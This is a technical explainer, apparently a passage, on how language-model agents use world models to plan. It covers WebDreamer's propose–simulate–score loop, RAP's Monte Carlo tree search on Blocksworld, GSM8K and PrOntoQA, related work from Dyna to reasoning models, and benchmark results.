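# Language models as world models for planning: how agents simulate actions before taking them, and what it gains

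## What does it mean to plan with a language model as the simulator?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a product on a website. Many of these agents are *reactive*, meaning that at each step the model reads what is on the screen and outputs the next action, without simulating or searching. An agent that plans with a language model as the simulator first uses the model to predict what each of several actions would lead to, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. A language model in this role is called a *world model* because it predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action.

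*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with its web agent, WebDreamer. On a shopping site, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes what each action would do to the page, then suggests a plausible next action and describes its result. Another call to GPT-4o rates the three simulated outcomes, and the agent clicks "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. Nothing happens on the site until that click, so if one of the options had been a button that submits an order, the agent could have evaluated it without buying anything.

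### States, actions and what the agent cannot see

The formal version of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $S$, each a complete description of the environment at one moment, and a set of actions $A$. A *transition* is one change from a state to the next, caused by an action or by the environment itself. The *transition function* gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state:

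$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

"Markov" means that once the agent knows the current state and action, earlier history does not improve the forecast. A *reward* is a number that measures success, and a *policy* is the model or rule that proposes the agent's actions. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

A table of coloured blocks fits this description well, since a list of which block sits on which covers everything that matters. A shopping site does not fit it well, because its state includes the stock database and whatever the server has stored about the session, while the agent sees only one page. That page, as a screenshot or as text, is the *observation*. Adding observations turns the model into a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Gu and colleagues write as $(S, A, O, T, R, \Omega)$. Here $O$ is the set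 of possible observations, $T: S \times A \to S$ is the transition function, $R$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $\Omega$ maps each state to what the agent sees of it, $o = \Omega(s)$.

Because one page reveals so little, the agent does better to act on its whole history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accordingly defines a policy as a distribution over actions given the history and the task $g$, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. A world model for this setting has to predict the next observation without access to the state. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the action and $o'$ for the observation that follows. In a single fixed environment with a countable set of states, Zhu's formula for the correct prediction becomes a sum over every possible current state $s$ and next state $s'$:

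$$\Pr(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_{s,\, s'} \Pr(s \mid h)\, \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, \Pr(o' \mid s')$$

From left to right, the three factors are a guess at the hidden state, the effect of the action on that state, and the page that the new state would produce. A language model writes one description instead of computing each factor separately, so errors from all three end up in that description.

When the agent types "Disk" into the text box, a model trained on text about many web shops can predict that a list of products will appear. It cannot work out which products from the current page, because they depend on hidden state, in this case a database that the agent has never seen. Better reasoning alone can therefore improve *fidelity*, the closeness of predicted transitions to those of the real environment, only up to a limit.

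### One model, three prompts

Planning needs something to propose actions, something to predict outcomes and something to rate them. A *scorer* is the model that does the rating, whether of a candidate action or of a predicted outcome. A single language model can fill all three roles if the program around it sends a different prompt for each. WebDreamer's prompts divide the work like this:

| Role | What the prompt supplies | What the model returns |
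|---|---|---|
| Policy | The user's objective, a screenshot with numbered elements, the address, the open tabs, the previous action | One action, such as a click on a numbered button |
| World model | A screenshot, the actions and changes simulated so far, the action to simulate | A description of what will appear, disappear or change |
| Scorer | The user's intent, the actions taken, the current page, the predicted changes | Success or failure, and whether the steps are on the right track |

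The world-model prompt doesn't include the user's goal. This is sensible because a link leads to the same page whatever the user hopes to find. Leaving the goal out may also reduce bias toward predicting the result the user wants.

The program converts the scorer's reply into a number: 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for one on track, and 0 for a wrong turn. It averages over several simulated futures and several ratings, which can produce a score like 0.8. The score is an estimate made before the agent acts, whereas the reward depends on what the agent actually achieves. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has long used such estimates under the name *value function*.

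The three roles form a *propose–simulate–score loop*, in which the agent proposes several actions, predicts the outcome of each, rates the outcomes, executes the best action and repeats. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) had already split one model in a similar way for puzzles and reasoning problems, in a system called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). The same model draws an action from $p(a \mid s_t, c)$ and the next state from $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c')$, using different prompts, $c$ and $c'$, for the two steps.

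Why should a model trained to continue text be able to do both jobs? Zhu's answer starts from a record of someone's actions and their results, laid out as one long sequence. The probability of the next action and the observation after it splits into two factors:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

The left factor is a policy and the right factor is a world model, so a model that learns to continue such records well learns both. Ordinary text contains many looser records of this kind, such as manuals and accounts of what someone did and what happened as a result. Zhu also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions cause, especially for unfamiliar actions or many steps ahead. This warning applies to every system of this type.

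In *self-simulation*, the same model writes a prediction and then scores it. The prediction adds no facts about the shop that the model didn't already have. Writing it out may still help, as it does with long multiplication, but this has to be tested. One useful comparison is *reranking*, in which the scorer rates the candidate actions directly, without predicted outcomes. If simulation does no better than reranking, the predictions haven't helped. Another comparison is to show the scorer the *true next observation*, which is what the environment returns after the action. The gap in performance between simulation and this method indicates how much a more accurate world model could still add.

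### Acting after each look, or searching a tree

WebDreamer decides by *model predictive control*, a method from control engineering. The planner simulates a fixed number of steps ahead, executes only the first action, observes what really happened, and plans again from there. The number of simulated steps is the *planning horizon*, $H$. In symbols, with $A_t$ as the list of candidates,

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t}\ \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t, a))$$

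where $\mathrm{sim}$ returns the imagined future that begins with action $a$. For any horizon beyond one step, the simulation also has to invent the later actions. Replanning is what makes the method tolerant of error. If the "Electronics" page turns out to look nothing like the prediction, the agent discards the prediction and continues from the real page. It cannot undo a click that has already changed something, though. And where a control engineer would optimise over whole sequences of actions, this agent chooses from a short list. An action that the policy never proposes cannot win, however good the simulation.

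The horizon also settles how much the planner leans on the world model and how much on the scorer. Gao, Parr and Konidaris (2026), in *AMBI*, who study the control of simulated robots, maximise the expected value of a sum of this form:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^H Q(s_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

The first part adds up the predicted rewards within the horizon. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $Q$ estimates the rewards after the horizon. A short horizon relies mostly on $Q$, while a long one relies more on the world model, whose errors can compound from step to step. In a web task the reward arrives only on completion, so for most of the task the first part is zero and the plan's value depends on the scorer's rating of the last imagined page.

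*Tree search* lets a planner compare several possible futures. Each node of the tree is a state and each branch an action, and the planner can return to an earlier node when a sequence of actions looks unpromising. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows the tree over many rounds, favouring branches that are promising or little explored, and uses the results of each round to guide the next. Hu and Shu (2023) point out in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* that chess and Go have perfect world models, because each move leads to exactly one known position. This gave game programs an advantage, since everyday problems have no such model.

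A planner can combine the two schemes by running a tree search at every step and executing one action from it. RAP instead completes its search inside the language model, without feedback from an environment, so a wrong prediction stays in the tree unless the search itself moves to other branches.

A third option on websites is *tree search with real interactions*, in which the agent executes actions in the environment and resets it to go back. Gu and colleagues compare WebDreamer with an agent of this type, which returns to a page by resetting a test site and repeating its earlier clicks. An agent can't do this on a real shop's website, because the site can't be reset and clicking some buttons spends money. A resettable test site is one example of an *explicit simulator*, which is an environment copy, formal model or program that computes transitions by fixed rules.

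### From Dyna to text

Agents that learn a model of their environment are much older than language models. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton (1991) described an agent that learns a model of its actions' effects and plans with it in small increments, and he acknowledged that such models are "ofttimes incorrect". Dyna-style methods update the policy or value function with simulated transitions as though they had happened, often mixing in real ones. When the agent acts, it uses the policy that earlier planning has improved and does no further planning.

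In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) applied the idea to neural networks that learn from video-game images. They recorded observations from a game and trained a large network to predict how the game would continue. A much smaller controller then learned to play inside the network's predictions, which they call a "hallucinated dream". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits their work as the first to make this succeed at scale from raw pixels. In a task based on the game Doom, a controller trained only inside the learned model played the real game with no further training.

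MuZero, published in 2020 for Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, chose each action by running Monte Carlo tree search with its learned model. The model's states are compact lists of numbers with no readable meaning. *DynamAuction* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, explains that the model is trained to support predictions of value and reward and need not reconstruct the full environment. MuZero's success is early evidence that a world model can be useful for planning while leaving out most of what is on the screen.

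Language models changed two things. First, predicted states became text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *text world model* as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state. The input may be an image, but the output is text that a person can read and another prompt can reuse. Second, the simulator no longer had to be trained on the environment. Ha and Schmidhuber had to record their game before simulating it, whereas RAP and the GPT-4o version of WebDreamer prompt an existing model and rely on its general knowledge, which may not cover the case.

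Language models are attractive as simulators partly because there is far more text to train on than recorded interaction. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, estimates that the internet holds around ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with around a billion recorded sequences of observation, action and next observation. These figures are rough, but the gap would remain large even if they were off by a good deal. Researchers have since moved from using language models without further training to training them as simulators. Gu and colleagues also trained a small world model, Dreamer-7B, on more than 3.1 million recorded web interactions, and the WMA agent, developed at the same time, uses a world model trained on the sites where the agent works.

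### Planning with a world model and training with one

Dyna and MuZero differ in when they use their models, and this difference matters for language models too. In *decision-time planning*, the agent runs the world model after seeing the current state, to choose its current action. In *background planning*, the agent trains on simulated experience, which improves the policy it uses for many later decisions. WebDreamer plans at decision time. A developer who trained an agent on thousands of imagined shop pages, then released it to act without simulating, would be using background planning.

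Gao and colleagues describe the tradeoff between decision-time and background planning in terms of computation. Decision-time planning concentrates computation on futures that could follow from the present state, but the agent has to wait for the result before every action. Background planning spreads its computation over all the decisions the policy will ever make. Their system falls between the two, running a short period of reinforcement learning inside the world model before each action.

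A bad prediction also affects the two uses differently. At decision time, it can lead to one bad choice, but the next real observation replaces it. In training, the agent may learn a habit that works only in the simulator. Zhu notes that training on simulated experience depends on the model's accuracy, particularly in situations unlike those in the model's training data.

### The test environments

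Eight environments recur in the experiments on language world models. The three that RAP uses are self-contained problems:

- **Blocksworld** asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks into specified stacks. A state is the arrangement of the blocks.
- **GSM8K** is a collection of school mathematics problems in words. RAP treats the values worked out so far as the state and the next sub-question as the action.
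- **PrOntoQA** tests logical deduction from stated facts and rules. The state is the fact under consideration, and the action is the choice of a rule to apply to it.

**ALFWorld** is a household in text form, where the agent has to find, move and use objects by written commands. The remaining four are about websites, and they differ in whether the experimenter can reset them:

- **WebArena** consists of working websites that researchers host themselves, so that they can restore them after each attempt.
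- **VisualWebArena** adds tasks that depend on images. Gu and colleagues use 233 human-checked tasks from it, on a classified-ads site, a shop and a copy of the forum site Reddit.
- **Online-Mind2Web** has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. Its automatic judge agrees with human judges 85% of the time, an error rate to keep in mind when two agents score within a few points of each other.
- **Mind2Web-Live**, in the version that Gu and colleagues use, has 104 tasks on 69 real websites, and it counts a task as done only if the agent passes every one of a set of marked intermediate steps.

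## How does Reasoning via Planning search through predicted states?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. On a Blocksworld problem, the model lists moves without writing out where the blocks are after each one. It can easily pick up a block that is buried under another, and it can't undo a bad first move. Hao and colleagues designed Reasoning via Planning (RAP) to fix both problems. The model writes out the new state after every action, and a search program can return to any earlier state and try a different action.

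### States, actions and ratings

A Blocksworld state is a list of short statements, such as "the red block is clear", "the blue block is on the table" and "the hand is empty". A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it. The agent can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block or stack it on one. To predict a transition, RAP gives the model the rules, some worked examples, the current state and the action, and the model describes what changes. For picking up a brown block, the model would write that the hand now holds the block and that the block is no longer on the table. The program then deletes the statements that are no longer true and adds the new ones, so the model doesn't have to repeat the statements that haven't changed.

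For GSM8K, each action in RAP is a sub-question, and predicting the next state means answering it with arithmetic. There is no outside environment for the prediction to match. In one problem from RAP's prompt, three fireflies are dancing, four less than a dozen join them, and two fly away. The first sub-question is how many joined. Acting as the world model, the language model answers 12 − 4 = 8, and the 8 becomes part of the next state. The next sub-question is how many remain, and the answer is 3 + 8 − 2 = 9.

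The search works similarly on PrOntoQA. If the current fact is that Stella is a butterfly, the policy may pick the rule that butterflies are lepidopterans, and the world model derives the next fact, that Stella is a lepidopteran.

RAP rates each step to guide the search. Hao and colleagues call these ratings rewards, but they are the planner's own estimates and can be wrong about whether a step helps.

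| Rating | How RAP computes it | Where RAP uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Action likelihood | The log probability that the model gives to the action's words in the current state | Blocksworld |
| State confidence | The share of the most common answer among several sampled ones | GSM8K |
| Self-evaluation | The probability that the model's next word is "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the step is good | GSM8K, PrOntoQA |
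| Task heuristic | The number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets | Blocksworld |

In Blocksworld, a state that meets every goal condition also earns a very large bonus, so that the search is sure to choose that plan. In GSM8K, RAP combines self-evaluation $r_1$ and state confidence $r_2$ in a weighted geometric mean:

$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a self-evaluation of 0.81 and a confidence of 0.49 give a score of 0.63. Because the formula multiplies the two, a useless sub-question gets a low score even when confidence in its answer is high.

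How well each rating works depends on the problem. A Blocksworld move is short and formulaic, so its probability is a fair guide to how likely the model is to choose that move. But a sub-question in mathematics can be worded in many ways, and the wording also affects its probability. On the first 300 GSM8K problems, adding self-evaluation to state confidence raised the accuracy of RAP's combined answer from 49.0% to 50.3%. Adding action likelihood instead lowered it to 44.3%.

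### One iteration of the search

RAP runs Monte Carlo tree search over the predicted states. This is a single-agent version of an algorithm first used for Go, so it doesn't model an opponent's replies (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Each iteration has four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and back-propagation.

During selection, the program starts at the initial state and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which is a node without children. At each node $s$ it computes a number for every available action $a$ and takes the action with the highest one:

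$$U(a) = Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. $N$ is the number of earlier visits to $s$, and $n_a$ is the number of earlier visits to the child node that $a$ leads to. The square root term is a bonus for less-visited branches, and $w$ sets its weight.

Suppose the program has visited the parent 4 times and $w = 1$. Child A has a $Q$ of 0.6 and 3 visits, while child B has a $Q$ of 0.5 and 1 visit:

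$$\text{A: } 0.6 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 4}{3}} \approx 1.28 \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 4}{1}} \approx 1.68$$

The program chooses B, although A looks better so far. If this visit lowers B's $Q$ to 0.3, the totals become 1.33 for A and 1.20 for B, and the search goes back to A.

The formula divides by the number of visits, so it is undefined for an action that the program has never tried. RAP initially estimates $Q$ for such an action from the step's own rating, which takes little compute. With a budget of only 10 or 20 iterations, this first estimate has a large influence on which actions the program explores.

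Expansion adds children to the leaf. The program collects up to $d$ actions, and the world model predicts the state after each. In the simulation phase, the program performs a *rollout* from one of the new states. It repeatedly takes the action with the best immediate rating and predicts the next state, until it reaches an end state or the depth limit. The rollout skips ratings that take a lot of compute, such as state confidence, which needs several samples.

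Back-propagation updates $Q$ for every action on the path, using the ratings of the steps that came after it. For GSM8K and PrOntoQA, $Q$ is the best average rating found on any continuation,

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = \max\ \mathrm{avg}(r_t, \dots, r_l)$$

where $l$ is the last step of the continuation. Taking the average keeps a long chain of reasoning from winning merely because it has more steps to add up.

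When the iterations run out, RAP picks one path from the tree. Hao and colleagues tried either following the highest $Q$ from the root or choosing the path to the most visited leaf, but the path from the highest-scoring iteration often worked best. For GSM8K, where only the final number matters, RAP can also combine answers from different iterations, which Hao and colleagues call aggregation.

### A four-move problem

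One worked example in RAP's Blocksworld prompt starts with the yellow block on the orange one and the red and blue blocks sitting separately on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue and yellow on red.

The three legal moves at the start are to pick up red, pick up blue, or unstack yellow. The model predicts the state after each. None of these states meets a goal condition, so only the action likelihood distinguishes the moves. Suppose the model mistakenly gives "pick up blue" the highest likelihood. The rollout might then stack blue on red, take yellow off orange, and put yellow on blue. If the depth limit is four moves, the rollout ends with neither goal condition met, and back-propagation gives "pick up blue" a low $Q$.

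In the next iteration, the bonus for neglected branches favors the other two moves, so the program tries "unstack yellow". The predicted state has yellow in the hand and orange clear. Yellow can now go on the table, on red, on blue or back on orange. Stacking it on red meets one of the two goal conditions, which raises that move's rating. The rollout then picks up orange and stacks it on blue. Both conditions now hold, the resulting bonus raises the $Q$ of all four moves, and RAP returns them as its plan.

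If the model's prediction in this example wrongly left out that orange became clear once yellow was lifted off, the program would not list "pick up orange" as a legal move, and the search would miss the solution on that branch.

### Results in 2023

Hao and colleagues ran most of their tests with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta that is now long out of date. Their first Blocksworld set had 30 problems that need two moves, 57 that need four and 114 that need six, with at most five blocks in each. The figures are the percentage of problems solved:

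| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, LLaMA-33B | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Same, any of 10 sampled plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

RAP with 20 iterations solved 64% of all the problems, a third more than GPT-4 did with chain of thought. Nearly all of that lead comes from the shorter problems. On six-move problems, RAP solved 42% and GPT-4 solved 40%, a difference of about two problems. RAP's lead over LLaMA-33B, the model it runs on, is much larger. Extra attempts don't explain that lead, since sampling ten plans barely helped LLaMA-33B.

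Hao and colleagues then moved to Llama-2 70B and the full set of 602 problems, with 10 iterations per problem. In the "easy" setting, the examples in the prompt need as many moves as the test problem does, which means that someone has to know that number beforehand. In the "hard" setting the examples are random. The last column covers all lengths together:

| Setting and method | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | All |
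|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, chain of thought | 49 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Easy, RAP | 100 | 99 | 75 | 61 | 32 | 32 | 65 |
| Hard, chain of thought | 22 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hard, RAP | 67 | 76 | 74 | 48 | 17 | 9 | 51 |

In the hard setting, RAP still solved about half of the eight-move problems but only 9% of the twelve-move ones. It also did worse on two-move problems than on four-move ones there, probably because random examples are usually much longer than a two-move problem. These runs used an improved prompt as well as a larger model. As the search goes deeper and the remaining problem gets shorter, RAP shortens the examples to match, and Hao and colleagues report that this helps a lot.

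RAP's gains outside Blocksworld were smaller. On GSM8K, the natural baseline is self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer; it reached 46.8% with ten samples. RAP reached 48.6% with ten iterations, or 51.6% with aggregation, although one iteration takes many more model calls than one sampled chain. On 500 PrOntoQA problems, RAP produced a fully correct proof 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for chain of thought. The gap in final answers was narrower (94.2% compared with 87.8%), as expected, since a model can guess "true" or "false" correctly even when its proof is faulty.

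### What the rules of Blocksworld supplied

In the Blocksworld experiments, the program generated the legal moves from the rules of the domain and computed the task heuristic by comparing the predicted state with the goal. Because these two important parts of the system did not come from the language model, the results don't prove that LLaMA-33B could simulate a table of blocks well enough for planning.

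The list of legal moves is a considerable help. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to list every legal move in a Blocksworld state. With its reasoning mode off, the model got the list right in 1 case out of 50. It kept confusing "pick up", which applies to blocks on the table, with "unstack". With reasoning on, it succeeded in at least 48 of 50. LLaMA-33B had no such mode, and the chain-of-thought baseline had to avoid illegal moves using only the written rules.

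*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a more direct comparison, on the task of moving three blocks close together. Monte Carlo search with a prompted language model as a full world model scored 0.0 and had not finished after ten steps. With the search restricted to an estimated set of feasible actions, the agent scored 3.75 and finished in five steps. With a perfect list of feasible actions, it scored 5.0 and finished in two. The experiment is small and uses a different task, but it suggests that part of RAP's margin came from the list of legal moves.

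Legal moves and search were still not enough. Hao and colleagues switched the ratings on and off in Blocksworld:

| Ratings in use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Self-evaluation only | 14% |
| Goal conditions met only | 21% |
| Action likelihood only | 46% |
| Action likelihood and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

In every row, the program supplied legal moves and LLaMA-33B predicted states, but without a rating the system solved almost nothing. The most useful rating was the action likelihood, which also comes from LLaMA-33B. So the model contributed a great deal, at least in guiding which move to try.

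The language model's contribution as a world model is harder to judge. The goal count compares the predicted state with the goal, and the likelihood prompt presents it as the start of a new problem, so bad predictions would have damaged both of the main ratings. The predictions must therefore have been good enough for short plans. But a program that can list the legal moves already tracks which blocks are clear and what the hand is holding, and a few more lines of code would compute the exact effect of each move. The experiment did not include a run with those exact transitions, which would have shown how much the language model's errors hurt the results. Blocksworld gives good evidence that search guided by a language model's likelihoods works, but weaker evidence that anyone needs a language model to predict the states. GSM8K and PrOntoQA give clearer evidence on this point because the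 model had to derive each new state itself, and the gains there were modest.

### One rollout, one outcome

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, doubt that RAP's rollouts give Monte Carlo tree search the value estimates it needs. In Go, a program can play many games from the same position, and if it wins nine out of ten, 0.9 is a sensible estimate of the position's value. Each game also ends in an objective win or loss. RAP performs only one rollout per node, and on a question-answering task the rollout ends in another answer that the model has to rate. Gan and colleagues say that more than 30 simulations are usually required, and they are uncertain how much the rollouts contribute to RAP's success. Their own system drops rollouts and relies on the model's self-evaluation, weighted by its stated confidence.

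I would not press this objection equally everywhere.

In Blocksworld, each transition has one outcome and the program can check the goal, so RAP needs only one rollout that reaches the goal, not an accurate average over many. In GSM8K, nothing checks the final answer, and a confident but wrong chain of reasoning can get high ratings at every step. This difference fits the conclusion of Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that tree search works best where end states can be reliably verified.

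RAP can also choose badly when an action's outcome depends on chance. In *PlanU*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) note that RAP queries its world model several times and keeps the most frequent outcome as the next state. In their example, stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. A planner that keeps only the most frequent outcome treats B as earning 1 and prefers it, although B earns 0.6 on average. When they made Blocksworld actions fail 20% of the time, several language-model planning methods performed significantly worse.

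### Tree of Thoughts, the contemporary alternative

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as RAP, also searches a tree with a language model but has no separate world model. Each node contains the problem and the "thoughts" written so far, where a thought is a coherent piece of text such as one equation. The model proposes next thoughts and rates the resulting partial solutions, and a breadth-first or depth-first search decides which to keep. The search doesn't count visits or pass values back up the tree.

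Tree of Thoughts is best known for its test on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first thought might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The next could be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the game. At each step, GPT-4 labels the candidates "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the best five. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, against 4% for chain of thought. It still solved 45% when it kept only one candidate per step. Chain of thought reached 49% when a game counted as solved if any of 100 sampled chains was right.

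The list of remaining numbers is effectively a state, and the model writes it together with the action. RAP uses a separate prompt for the transition, so the practical question is whether that separation helps. Hamm and Ajanovic compared the two approaches within the same tree search. With depth-first search and reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B solved 47 of 50 Blocksworld problems when it wrote the action and state together. It solved 45 when it wrote them separately, and used about twice as many tokens. Hamm and Ajanovic had expected separation to help, and they suspect that more queries give the model more chances to make a mistake.

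### When the world is simpler than the policy

*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) proposes using description length to predict when a separate world model will help. A language model is likely to be more useful as a world model than as a policy alone if the world model takes substantially less information to describe than the policy does.

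Their examples are multiplication, travel planning and moving objects around a household. A policy that multiplies in one step needs, in effect, a table of products, which has 81 million entries for two four-digit numbers. Long multiplication needs only the single-digit times table and a rule for carrying. Similarly, if 100 cities each have direct flights to five others, a list of those flights has 500 entries, but a policy needs 9,900 entries, one giving the next flight for each pair of current city and destination. A planner can search the list of flights to work out a route that nobody has written down.

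Learning theory gives a reason to expect the shorter description to be more reliable. If a rule that takes $|h|$ bits to write down fits $m$ random training examples perfectly, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its error rate on new examples satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \frac{|h| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

so a shorter rule needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. The text that trains a language model is not a random sample of planning problems, which means that the formula supports the direction of the argument but can't give a number for any particular model.

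Zhao and colleagues also built a planner, LLM-MCTS, on this idea. For household tasks, the language model supplies a prior belief about the state of the world, such as where objects are likely to be, and a policy that guides the tree search. On complex, unfamiliar tasks, LLM-MCTS did much better than the search alone or the language model as a policy.

The criterion has limits. For many everyday tasks, the policy is shorter than the world model. Instructions for making tea fit in a few lines, but a model of everything that could happen in a kitchen does not. Searching with the world model is also itself a policy, and describing it takes only the world model plus a short search procedure. The best policy can therefore never be much longer than the world model, unless it has to answer without working anything out. That condition fairly described prompting a language model for an action in 2023,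 but it does not hold for a model that can reason at length before it answers.

Blocksworld can be solved without search by putting every block on the table, then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This always reaches the goal, though the plan may not be the shortest. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini models often adopt this strategy in their reasoning.

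### Reasoning models without an outer search

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can note the position of the blocks, try a move and abandon it within one reply, without a program like RAP around them. This is now enough for the kind of problem RAP was used to solve. Hamm and Ajanovic found that GPT-5 solved all of their Blocksworld problems when they only asked for a plan, compared with 6 out of 10 for GPT-4o. They note that a proper test of GPT-5 would need harder problems.

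Smaller models can still benefit from an outer search. Qwen3-14B solved 3 of 50 problems when asked directly, 23 with its reasoning mode on, and 47 with tree search added. The tree search result comes from problems with plans of at most eight moves, so it somewhat overstates the gain.

PlanBench, a benchmark suite for planning, includes a variant called Mystery Blocksworld that keeps the rules but renames the actions and relations, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about stacking blocks. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 92% of 300 ordinary puzzles with chain of thought but only 18% of the renamed ones. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse on the renamed puzzles, falling from 81% to 8%. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did well on both versions, although solving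 a renamed puzzle typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

Results on other PlanBench sets vary by model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) covers Mystery Blocksworld, a warehouse domain and two logistics domains. On their own, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% across the four domains, GPT-5-mini 76.6% and Gemini-2.5-flash 74.7%. Adding a pipeline that uses a formal planning language raised the two weaker models to about 90% and made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash.

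PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 moves. Corrêa and colleagues wrote much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans that can exceed 1,000 moves, and checked every plan with a validation program. The models had no tools, and each had 45 problems to solve in the ordinary wording and again with every name replaced by a random string:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
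|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |

The strongest classical planner in the comparison solved 29. The random names are a weaker test than they seem, because Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld from its structure alone and could draw on what it had learned about the game. Even so, RAP's tree adds little on five-block problems for a model that can solve problems with hundreds of blocks in a single reply. An outer simulation is easier to justify when the rules are unknown to the agent and it can't check the goal by comparing two lists, as on most websites.

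## How do web agents simulate a click before making it?

A browser can list every link and button on a page, much as RAP's program could list the legal moves in Blocksworld. But it has no rule for predicting what a click will do, because the code that responds often runs on the website's server, where the agent can't see it. WebDreamer and the WMA (world-model-augmented) agent therefore use a language model to write a short description of what the click would change.

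### From a handful of candidates to one click

At each step, WebDreamer gives GPT-4o a screenshot of the page and samples several possible actions. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, move between tabs and addresses, or stop and give an answer.

Some pages offer a dozen sensible actions and others only one, so a list of fixed length will often include poor actions. Another call to GPT-4o filters the list before any simulation. Gu and colleagues designed the filter to keep any action that might help later, even indirectly. It must keep at least one action, and if it keeps only one, simulation can't affect the choice.

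The world model then describes only what each remaining action would change, because a page can run to thousands of tokens and a typical action alters a handful of elements. Li and colleagues call this *delta prediction*. They report that, for simulations of only a few steps, written descriptions of changes are about as useful for rating actions as predicted page code. The descriptions get worse faster than the other formats as the simulation goes deeper. This matters little for WebDreamer's main results, which use a planning horizon of one step because longer simulations did worse.

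GPT-4o then rates each predicted outcome 1 (complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong). The scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may not match the real site, and an instruction to treat an unreasonable prediction as a probable failure. This check is unreliable when GPT-4o also wrote the prediction, because it will probably accept its own mistakes.

The agent executes the action with the highest average rating and keeps looping until it chooses to stop, reaches the step limit or has repeated an action more than three times.

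Here is one decision with invented numbers, as an illustration. A user wants the cheapest electric kettle in the cart, and the page lists kettles by popularity. GPT-4o proposes sorting by price, adding the first kettle to the cart, scrolling down, and clicking "Gift cards". The filter drops the gift cards. The world model writes two predictions for each of the other actions, and the scorer rates each prediction three times, which makes six ratings per action:

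| Action | Predicted change | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by price | The cheapest kettle moves to the top | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Add the first kettle | The cart count rises to 1 and a confirmation appears | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
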